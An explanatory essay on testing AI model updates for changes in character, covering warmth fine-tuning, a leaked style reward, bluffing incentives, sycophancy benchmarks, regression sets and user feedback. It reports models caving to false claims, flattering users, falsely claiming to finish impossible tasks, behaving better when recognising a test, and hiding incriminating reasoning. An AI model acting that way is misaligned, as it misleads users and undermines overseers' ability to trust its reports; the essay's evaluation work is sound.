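*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint, describes an experiment using 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, containing 3,667 message pairs. The researchers rewrote every chatbot reply in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from Llama-8b up to GPT-4o. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about medicine, general knowledge, common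 falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and the largest increase was 8.6 points, on medical questions. The abstract cites increases of 10 to 30 points, so readers who know only the abstract will overestimate the typical effect. Still, the original models had error rates as low as 4% on some tasks, and in relative terms errors rose by about 60%.

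The gap grew in situations where a friend would find it hard to be honest. The warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals' when the user also stated a false belief, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length still left an average effect of 6.99 points. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues report that asking for warmth in a system prompt, without any training, produced a weaker and less consistent version of the same problem.

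The warm models still scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. A developer who ran only those checks, and then found that users enjoyed the new tone, would have good reason to release the update.

The study does not prove that a warm model has to be less accurate. The researchers trained on rewritten replies and did not separately reward accuracy, whereas a commercial developer would normally train for accuracy at the same time. They conclude that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default", which seems about right. The practical advice is to retest factual accuracy after a change of tone and to include upset and mistaken users in the test cases.

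### How the goblins spread

The warmth training covered every conversation in the data. OpenAI's goblins came from a style reward meant only for the Nerdy personality.

When OpenAI checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" had jumped and use of "gremlin" had risen by a smaller 52%, but neither increase looked especially alarming. No evaluation score had collapsed and no training metric had spiked, so there was no sign of which change had caused the increases.

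A bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy setting. Based on its figures, Nerdy had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The setting's system prompt accounted for some of this, since it told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But mentions had been rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was involved.

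The company used Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin", and the reward for Nerdy style immediately stood out for favouring the answers that had them. Nobody had intended this, but a creature metaphor is an easy way to sound playful.

The habit also spread to other settings, partly because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

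Because of this reuse, switching off Nerdy could not solve the whole problem. GPT-5.5 never had the setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The stopgap instruction in Codex, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

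The evidence for the spread is strong but circumstantial, because OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. Mentions of goblins are also easy to count, whereas unearned praise is harder to detect because it uses ordinary words. If the Nerdy reward had slightly favoured flattery instead, the habit could have spread in the same way through several generations of models before anyone could show it on a graph.

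### Why models bluff

Overconfidence can arise even without the influence of human preferences. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace it to how most tests are scored. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

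Some errors start in pretraining. A base model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, and if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but a developer who picks updates by benchmark scores will tend to select against that habit.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same work, gives a striking example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

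| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Gave no specific answer | 1% | 52% |

The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but it was wrong about three times as often. When the newer model answered, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for the older one. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, the newer model would score −4 and the older one −51. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have made the reverse of the April mistake by rejecting a clear improvement in honesty.

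Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds t. If t is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so a model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering and should decline. The researchers want this scoring in the main benchmarks, because one extra test for hallucination would have little effect alongside dozens that reward guessing.

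The same incentive exists when training rewards correctness. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small Qwen and Gemma models. The models were most overconfident when they were rewarded only for correct answers. Two rewards based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, left a Qwen model well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

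The details of such a reward matter. The Brier score penalises the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.30 if it says 100%, so it scores better by stating its true accuracy. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the gap without squaring it. The same model's expected penalty would then be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. This penalty is meant to curb overconfidence, but it would encourage it in any model that is right more than half the time.

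Human ratings can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, citing earlier work, that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and that reward models learn this preference. A confident made-up answer can then receive a higher reward than an honest "I'm not sure".

Penalizing misplaced confidence also requires questions with known correct answers, such as those in mathematics and trivia. For questions such as whether to leave a job or confront a relative, a developer still has to rely on people or other models to judge what makes a good answer.

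## Which tests can detect a change of character?

To find out whether an update is more sycophantic, developers need to test for at least three habits: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, leaning toward an opinion the user has stated, and endorsing a bad plan or a delusion. Overconfidence and false reports of finished work need separate tests. A model can improve on one of these behaviors and get worse on another.

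### Giving up a correct answer

The simplest test of sycophancy is to ask a question, get a correct answer and then object to it. Most earlier tests stopped after a few objections. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) let the argument run for up to 25 turns. A language model plays a user who is confidently wrong and never concedes. It answers each reply with a new one-sentence argument, choosing from 24 tactics that range from plain contradiction to emotional appeals. Another model scores how firmly each reply holds the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0, which the researchers call a collapse, means the tested model has asserted the false claim as its own view, without conditions.

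The researchers used 100 questions with a false factual premise and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype is true. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in collapse.

| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | False premise, within 25 | Stereotype, within 5 | Stereotype, within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
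| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

For each model, the false-premise figures include 2 to 8 questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, so its own results may be too favorable.

The length of a test can change its result. On stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra looked clearly better than Claude Sonnet 5 after five turns, but the two were level after 25. A developer who compared two versions over only five turns could miss a real difference or see one that later disappears.

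Few real users would argue for 25 turns with a fresh argument each time, so the 97% figure does not measure how often Gemini gives in during ordinary disagreements. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports much lower figures from a study in which the user only repeated the same false statement. Seven models affirmed it in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. The two studies also count differently. A model that gives in once in a 25-turn conversation has affirmed the claim in 4% of its responses, but SPINE would count the whole conversation as a collapse.

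A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on either test but be frustrating to use. SycEval, a benchmark that *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies to several open models, therefore reports two rates. "Regressive" sycophancy means switching from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure, and "progressive" means switching from a wrong answer to a right one. If an update lowers both rates, the model may just have become less responsive to pushback in general.

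### Leaning toward the user's opinion

In 2022, Anthropic published an early test of whether models repeat the answer a user prefers. Its researchers had language models write the test questions and found that larger models did this more often, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a much larger and more recent test. The researchers gave 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, decisions on which people already leaned one way, and collected the models' first responses. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the considerations for and against each person's leaning. All 102 models gave more considerations for it than against it. On average, they also flattered people and agreed with them. The researchers found no trend toward more sycophancy over time.

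A one-sided list isn't always a fault, because the person's first inclination may be right. A developer can test for sycophancy without judging whether it is right by asking about the same thing twice and changing only the opinion that the user states. Suppose a model calls an essay publishable 80% of the time when the user says they're proud of it and 30% of the time when the user says they dislike it. The essay is the same, so the 50-point gap comes from the user's opinion. If the gap was 20 points before the update, the update made the model more sycophantic.

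### Endorsing bad conduct and delusions

The ELEPHANT benchmark tests whether a model takes the user's side in personal matters. It draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapts it for four models, among them ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For posts whose writers were at fault, a judge model checks whether the reply validates the writer, avoids saying anything direct, or accepts the writer's framing of the problem. A separate part of the test, which needs no judge, takes a conflict in which readers sided with the writer and presents it again from the other party's point of view. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever is speaking.

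Fortune (2026) describes a Stanford study that put nearly 12,000 social prompts to 11 leading models. People who received a single response affirming their bad behaviour were then less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship, and more convinced that they had been right.

Tests for delusion reinforcement need longer conversations, because the model may encourage a delusion gradually. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 showed less sycophancy, escalation and delusion reinforcement than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface, though the updated models still showed a substantial amount of this behavior. Some conversations had nearly the same average score but developed quite differently from turn to turn. An average could give the same score to a model that begins badly and recovers as to one that begins sensibly and ends by confirming a delusion, though the second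 is surely worse.

Both studies also found that the chat product and the API, the interface programmers use to send prompts to a model, can give different results. In the delusion study, the same API endpoint reversed its behaviour within two months. A developer should therefore test the product that users will get, with its system prompt and settings in place. The test should also include memory. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, one of the researchers says evaluation methods lag behind the long, context-heavy conversations people now have with these models.

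### Which weaknesses fade and which grow

Tests of character can also go out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) reran 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. The expired effects lasted an average of about 16 months after publication, according to Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

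Six of the 11 findings on sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged. But three grew stronger, including the tendency to give praise that matches the user's preference. A developer who relied on a 2023 test of whether the model abandons correct answers could have seen the score improve with every release while the model's feedback on people's work became less honest.

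Queen and Zou count abandoning correct answers as expired, yet it appeared in most of SPINE's false-premise conversations. The most likely explanation is that newer models withstand the brief challenges in older tests but not a long argument that adapts to their replies. SPINE's adaptive user caused many more collapses than scripts written in advance. The subject may also matter. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly get popular models to abandon established climate science.

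The growth in praise is also compatible with the flat trend among the 102 models, because praising someone's work and listing arguments for their decision are different behaviours.

The finding that judge models rate their own output more highly also grew stronger. This matters for nearly every test in this section because a model does the scoring. A developer that grades an update with its own models should at least check the result with a judge from another company.

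### Measuring sycophancy in the live product

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025. By August it had an offline test and a measurement on live traffic, and it published the results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The offline test used fixed messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a bad response. On this test, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main, its replacement for everyday questions, scored 0.052, and gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI scored a random sample of responses to real users and found sycophancy 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

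The offline score fell by 64%, so the two methods roughly agree. This agreement is reassuring because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward, and a model may do well on a test that resembles its reward without improving much elsewhere. Still, if similar graders scored the live responses, both methods could miss the same subtle flattery. OpenAI gave only relative changes for live traffic, so outsiders can't tell how common sycophancy was to begin with. A random sample also contains few responses to people in a crisis. Sampling those conversations separately may help, since the model in a simulated experiment by Williams and colleagues misbehaved only toward a susceptible 2% of users.

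A developer can do something similar before release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content on user traffic with identifying details removed. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most use happens there. Both practices would suit a test of sycophancy.

Comparing such figures over several years is harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. The difference between the 0.052 from 2025 and a score from a newer test is therefore not reliable evidence of a trend. To compare two versions, the developer has to run both through the same test with the same grader. OpenAI did this for users under 18 and found that GPT-6 Astra handled emotional reliance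 better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### False reports of the model's own work

To check whether a model lies about what it has done, testers give it a task it can't complete and see whether it admits this. A sycophancy test won't reveal such lies. OpenAI ran several versions of this test on gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3. In coding tasks with an obstacle such as missing network access, the deception rate fell from 47% with o3 to 17% with gpt-5-thinking. It fell from 61% to 11% when browsing tools were broken, and from 87% to 9% when a question referred to a missing image.

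These are big improvements, but OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The results therefore show that it learned to admit failure on such tasks, but are weaker evidence that it would be honest in an unfamiliar situation.

Another method is to replay real tasks with the new model. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and monitors flagged it for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. Realistic tasks help because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

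In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) told coding agents to do something that contradicted their project's documentation. Some agents always complied without mentioning the conflict, and others never did. The same model could behave differently when run in a different harness, the software that connects it to its tools. Parikh recorded what each agent did separately from what it said it had done, which is essential for checking whether the two match.

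### Calibration

An update can make a model more accurate but worse calibrated. To test for this, a developer can ask both versions the same 100 questions and have each state its confidence in every answer.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65% | 70% |
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 90% |
| Gap | 5 points | 20 points |

Accuracy rose by 5 points, so a benchmark table would show an improvement. But the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 5 points to 20. If each version always states its average confidence, a user who double-checks any answer given with less than 80% confidence will check all of the old version's answers and can catch its 35 mistakes. The same user will check none of the new version's answers and miss its 30 mistakes.

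The Brier score picks up the problem. When confidence is the same for every answer, it equals

accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + gap²

The old version scores 0.2275 + 0.0025 = 0.23, and the new one scores 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. Lower is better, so the new version is worse by this measure even though it is right more often.

A single average can also hide bad calibration. Suppose a model is 90% confident but only 60% accurate on medical questions, and 60% confident but 90% accurate on arithmetic. With equal numbers of each, its confidence and accuracy both average 75%, so the overall gap is zero. Testers therefore group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group, and average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, which gives 30 points in this example.

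Most users see a model's confidence expressed in words such as "definitely" or "it might be", not as a percentage, so a developer should also test whether wrong answers sound more certain after an update. Readers can estimate how sure each answer sounds, and the developer can compare their estimates with the share of answers that are right.

### Comparing two versions item by item

Averages also hide which answers changed. To find out, a developer keeps a fixed regression set, a collection of prompts that every version must answer, and compares the results one prompt at a time. An item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version loses:

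negative flip rate = items lost ÷ items the old version got right

On 1,000 questions, with the same accuracies as before (65% and 70%), the new version might lose 10 right answers and gain 60, or lose 150 and gain 200, for a net gain of 50 either way. In the first case, the negative flip rate is 1.5% and the outcome changes on 7% of prompts. In the second, those figures are 23% and 35%, and many users will find that something they relied on has stopped working.

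Some outcomes will differ between the old and new versions by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. A developer should therefore first run the old version twice on the same prompts and count how many outcomes differ. If 5% differ without any update, 7% differing after an update isn't alarming.

In August 2026 Sheng and Lu tested whether various signals could predict negative flips without checking every answer. On six pairs of open models, they found no signal that worked for every task and update. The model's confidence was most useful on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same answer was more often useful. Combining several signals rarely did better than using the best one. Sheng and Lu also experimented with using the signals to send risky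 questions back to the old model. That could limit the damage from an update, but a developer still has to run the regression set to find out what has changed.

Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, compared versions of small text classifiers using a method that would work well for character. They made a change to each input that should not matter, such as adding spaces, and checked whether the classifier still gave the right label. After one update, accuracy on the original inputs rose from 46% to 73%, but the share of labels that stayed correct with extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. Those shares include only inputs that both versions had originally labelled correctly, so a difference in basic ability could not explain the fall.

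To test an assistant for sycophancy, the developer could add "I'm pretty sure it's B" to questions whose answer is A. Using only the questions that both versions answer correctly without the remark, the developer would then compare how often each version switches to B. If the new version switched more often, that would show that the update had made the model more sycophantic, even if its accuracy had improved.

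Companies that build on someone else's model can run regression tests too. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models and scored each category separately. Database and login code stayed stable, while tasks that required a strict data format changed more. One function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, though the model's name had not changed.

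None of these three studies tested character. Sheng and Lu measured only correctness, on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues studied classifiers, which don't hold conversations, and Chishti and colleagues scored code and formatting. A developer can use their methods, but a low negative flip rate on mathematics is no evidence that a model still gives honest advice.

The choice of prompts can bias the comparison. Developers often collect cases that the current model handles badly. A new version will tend to look better on such a set because the cases were chosen for the old model's failures. OpenAI notes this about a set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that it had designed to defeat earlier models. A regression set needs just as many cases that the old model handled well, or it can't show what the update made worse.

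The wording of the prompts also matters. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's score on identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months, as VentureBeat reported. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost the ability. Its behaviour had changed, and users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. A developer who asks each question in several ways can tell a lost ability from a change in behaviour.

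Outsiders also have to save answers from the old version before the provider retires it. In August, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) revisited 15 models from a study done in May and June and found that the provider had retired ten of them.

### Looking inside the model

All these tests judge what a model writes. Researchers can also look for a trait in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors did this for sycophancy, among other traits. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, then instructed it to be the opposite, and recorded its activations while it answered the same questions. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

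v = average activation when sycophantic − average activation when not

For any new answer with activation h, the score h · v / |v| measures how far the model has moved in the direction v. A developer could compare the average score before and after an update, and might see a shift before testers notice it in conversation.

The same method can score training data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* ranks post-training datasets by how strongly their examples point in the sycophancy direction. Scoring all the data for a 3-billion-parameter model took about 35 minutes on one graphics card. The paper also measures sycophancy at every checkpoint, or saved stage of training, that the models' developers released. OpenAI lacked roughly this information when it tried to explain the April 2025 update.

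This method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude. Training can change what a direction means, so a developer should recalculate it for the new version before trusting a comparison. One direction may not be enough to measure a trait. Tang and colleagues cite work suggesting that models represent sycophancy about facts differently from sycophancy about opinions.

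Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which testers can read more easily. In one SPINE conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly said that they detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. In its reasoning, the model had called agreement a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases of giving in that they analysed, so teaching such a model more facts would not fix the problem.

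Written reasoning may not remain this informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Expert hands-on testing

In April 2025 OpenAI overruled its expert testers partly because it had no numerical measure of their doubts. A developer could quantify such doubts without turning the testing into another benchmark.

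Each tester would talk to the old and new versions without knowing which was which, then say which flattered more. If there were no difference, the chance that eight testers would all pick the new version is 1 in 256. If all eight did pick it, that would be strong evidence of a change, provided they hadn't already compared notes, for example in a Slack channel, because then their opinions would not be independent.

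Written definitions would help too. Parikh uses a codebook, a list of behaviours with rules for recognising each one, and reports how often a model's ratings agree with a human's for each behaviour. Raw agreement can mislead because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

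In SPINE, a person and the judge model agreed on 88% of 100 replies, half of which the judge had marked as collapses. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.38 ÷ 0.5 = 0.76. That is good, though the two still disagreed on 12 replies. If agreement were low on a trait like "excessive warmth", a developer would need to define the trait better before letting it influence a launch.

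Some conversations need review by outside specialists. For an update to ChatGPT on October 3, 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how the model should respond to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. An ordinary product tester might well have found some of those responses kind and reassuring.

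Hands-on testing is worst at finding rare faults. If a model behaves badly in 2% of conversations, a team that holds 30 conversations has a 45% chance of seeing the fault, and would need about 150 for a 95% chance. Staff are also unlikely to talk to a model the way a lonely or delusional person would, or for as long. They may overlook a trait they got used to in the previous version, or dislike a new tone that does no harm.

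A tester's hunch is often most useful as the start of a proper measurement, as it was with OpenAI's goblins.

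## What can user feedback show, and where does it mislead?

Users find faults that nobody at the company thought to test for, partly because there are so many users. But users' approval in an A/B test also persuaded OpenAI to launch HH, the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH as soon as it came out.

Both groups may have judged the model fairly from what they saw. A user in an A/B test sees it praise their own idea, which is pleasant and might be deserved, but someone who sees a screenshot of it telling a stranger that a "soggy cereal cafe" has potential realises that the praise is worth nothing. The groups were also made up of different people, because OpenAI chose who got the trial version, while the people posting screenshots chose themselves.

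### Where feedback comes from

Developers can draw on at least seven sources of user feedback. Most of the biases in this table are inferred from who responds and what they can see, and researchers have measured only a few.

| Source | Who gives it | When it arrives | What it measures | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up and down | Users who bother to press a button | Within minutes | Reaction to one answer | Towards agreeable answers |
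| Side-by-side preferences | Users who see two answers to their own prompt | Hours to days | Which answer looks better on a first reading | Towards confident and agreeable answers |
| Return rates | Everyone in the trial, including people who never comment | After a day or a week at the earliest | Whether people come back | Towards anything habit-forming |
| Written reports | People with a strong experience and the patience to describe it | Hours to weeks | A particular experience, often in detail | Towards dramatic experiences |
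| Public complaints | Vocal and often technical users | Within hours | What people find annoying, alarming or funny | Towards faults that fit in a screenshot |
| Opt-in early testers | Volunteers, probably enthusiasts | Before launch | Opinions formed over repeated use | Towards what enthusiasts want |
| Staff use | Employees | Before launch and after | How the model does on their own work | Towards the staff's tasks and settings |

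Thumbs ratings come quickly and are easy to count, but a thumbs-down looks the same whether the answer was wrong or merely unwelcome. Suppose 10,000 answers draw 200 thumbs-ups and 100 thumbs-downs. An update then makes 1,000 of those answers flattering, and users give them twice as many thumbs-ups as before and half as many thumbs-downs. The totals become 220 and 95, so the share of positive ratings rises from 67% to 70% and the update looks like a small improvement.

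Side-by-side comparisons are cleaner because both answers respond to the same prompt, but the user still judges them by appearance. Two replies can look equally good when both describe running tests on some code but only one version actually ran them.

Written reports can give the earliest warning, but staff may misread them. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who were delighted with ChatGPT and believed it was revealing the mysteries of the universe. A system that sorted messages by satisfaction would have classified them as praise. Altman forwarded them to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, says this alerted the company to the new behaviour. OpenAI had no good way to find out how common such conversations were. Its investigators were looking for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, and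 the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

Anyone can test a public complaint by rerunning the prompt in its screenshot. However, people copy each other's tests and start looking for faults they have read about, so a thousand posts represent far fewer than a thousand independent observations. People are also more likely to share an absurd compliment, which is funny, than a slightly overconfident answer about tax, which is dull and may fool the person who received it.

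In May 2025, OpenAI promised an opt-in "alpha" phase that would let some users object to a model before launch. People "interested in giving us direct feedback" are probably more experienced with chatbots and more curious about new features than the average user. They could be very good at noticing that a model has become tiresome. They are less likely to include someone who talks to it alone for six hours a night, and that person might not report a problem anyway.

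Staff can miss faults when their setup differs from customers'. In autumn 2025 users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had got worse around the launch of a new model on September 15. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account of the investigation that followed, reports that the team had seen no immediate evidence of this in its own use or its main product metrics. One of the team's first steps was to move all OpenAI employees to the same setup as outside customers.

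### Experiments with flattering assistants

The best evidence on how people respond to flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The 2025 version reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the version published in Science in 2026 added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants. The Science version, which is the Stanford study that Fortune described, also surveyed 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

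In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what the writer had done. In the third, people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The researchers assigned the kind of reply at random, so they can attribute the differences to the replies.

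The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying claimed author (801) | Live chat about a real dispute (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
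| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the sycophantic replies higher in every experiment and trusted their source more. A developer who ran the live chat as an A/B test and measured only satisfaction and whether people wanted to return would have picked the version that left people less willing to apologise. The replies affected people's judgment less in the live chat than in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people already had a view of a conflict they had lived through.

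Cheng and colleagues also looked at the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. The messages are somewhat better evidence than the scales because writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, though the analysis was exploratory.

The first experiment also varied tone, making some replies warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Many complaints after the HH launch were about gushing language. A developer who removed the gushing but left the model still agreeing with users as much might stop the complaints without reducing the harm much.

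Asking users directly whether the model is honest would not help much either. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The experiments included only participants in the United States, each of whom had a single interaction, and measured people's intentions rather than whether they later apologised. The replies either endorsed people's actions or disapproved of them, with no neutral condition, so some of the preference for flattery may be a dislike of criticism. Two successive versions of a commercial model would normally differ less than these replies did, and the gap in ratings would be smaller too. The preference for flattery still fits what OpenAI's employees said about HH, which people preferred and came back to more often.

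### Why a high return rate is ambiguous

Return rates are useful because they include people who never press a feedback button, and they measure what people do instead of what they say they will do. But people return to a chatbot for very different reasons. It may have saved them an hour, flattered them, or given them broken code that they now need to fix. A good answer can even lower the return rate if it fully resolves the user's question.

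*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT on three types of conversation topic. The researchers began the work because testers seemed to be getting attached to ChatGPT's new, more human voice. They tracked four standard psychosocial outcomes, paying particular attention to loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

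Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice mode made no difference. On average, the heaviest ChatGPT users fared worst mentally and socially. Their conversations were also more emotional, and some included pet names or discussion of whether the AI was conscious.

This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. Participants chose how much to chat beyond what the study required, and someone who is already lonely may well chat more. Either explanation makes return rates a problem for developers. If heavy use makes people worse off, a rising rate may be a sign of harm. If struggling people use the product more, the rate gives extra weight to the users whose approval is the least reliable guide to their interests.

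The rate is also too coarse to reveal rare harm. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, but only about 7 people in an A/B test of 10,000. If an update led all seven to use ChatGPT every day, the daily return rate would rise by at most 0.07 percentage points, and the update would look slightly better.

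OpenAI kept pursuing usage after April. In October 2025 Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Companies normally want more customers, and some of these would surely have come for better reasons than flattery. But a team that has promised to increase daily users will find it hard to treat an increase as a warning.

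### When users are right and experts are wrong

Developers should consider user ratings as well as expert opinion when they judge a model's character. Experts have preferences too, and OpenAI says its own expert testing involves an element of "judgment and taste." The Model Behavior team, which was right about HH, had over the years helped turn ChatGPT from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. Many people like that warmth, but many others don't, and the team's idea of the right amount is also a preference. A small panel with strong views about prose could easily block a model that is plainer or chattier than its members like but serves most customers better. Users also know things that experts can't, such as whether an answer was too long for them or whether it solved their problem.

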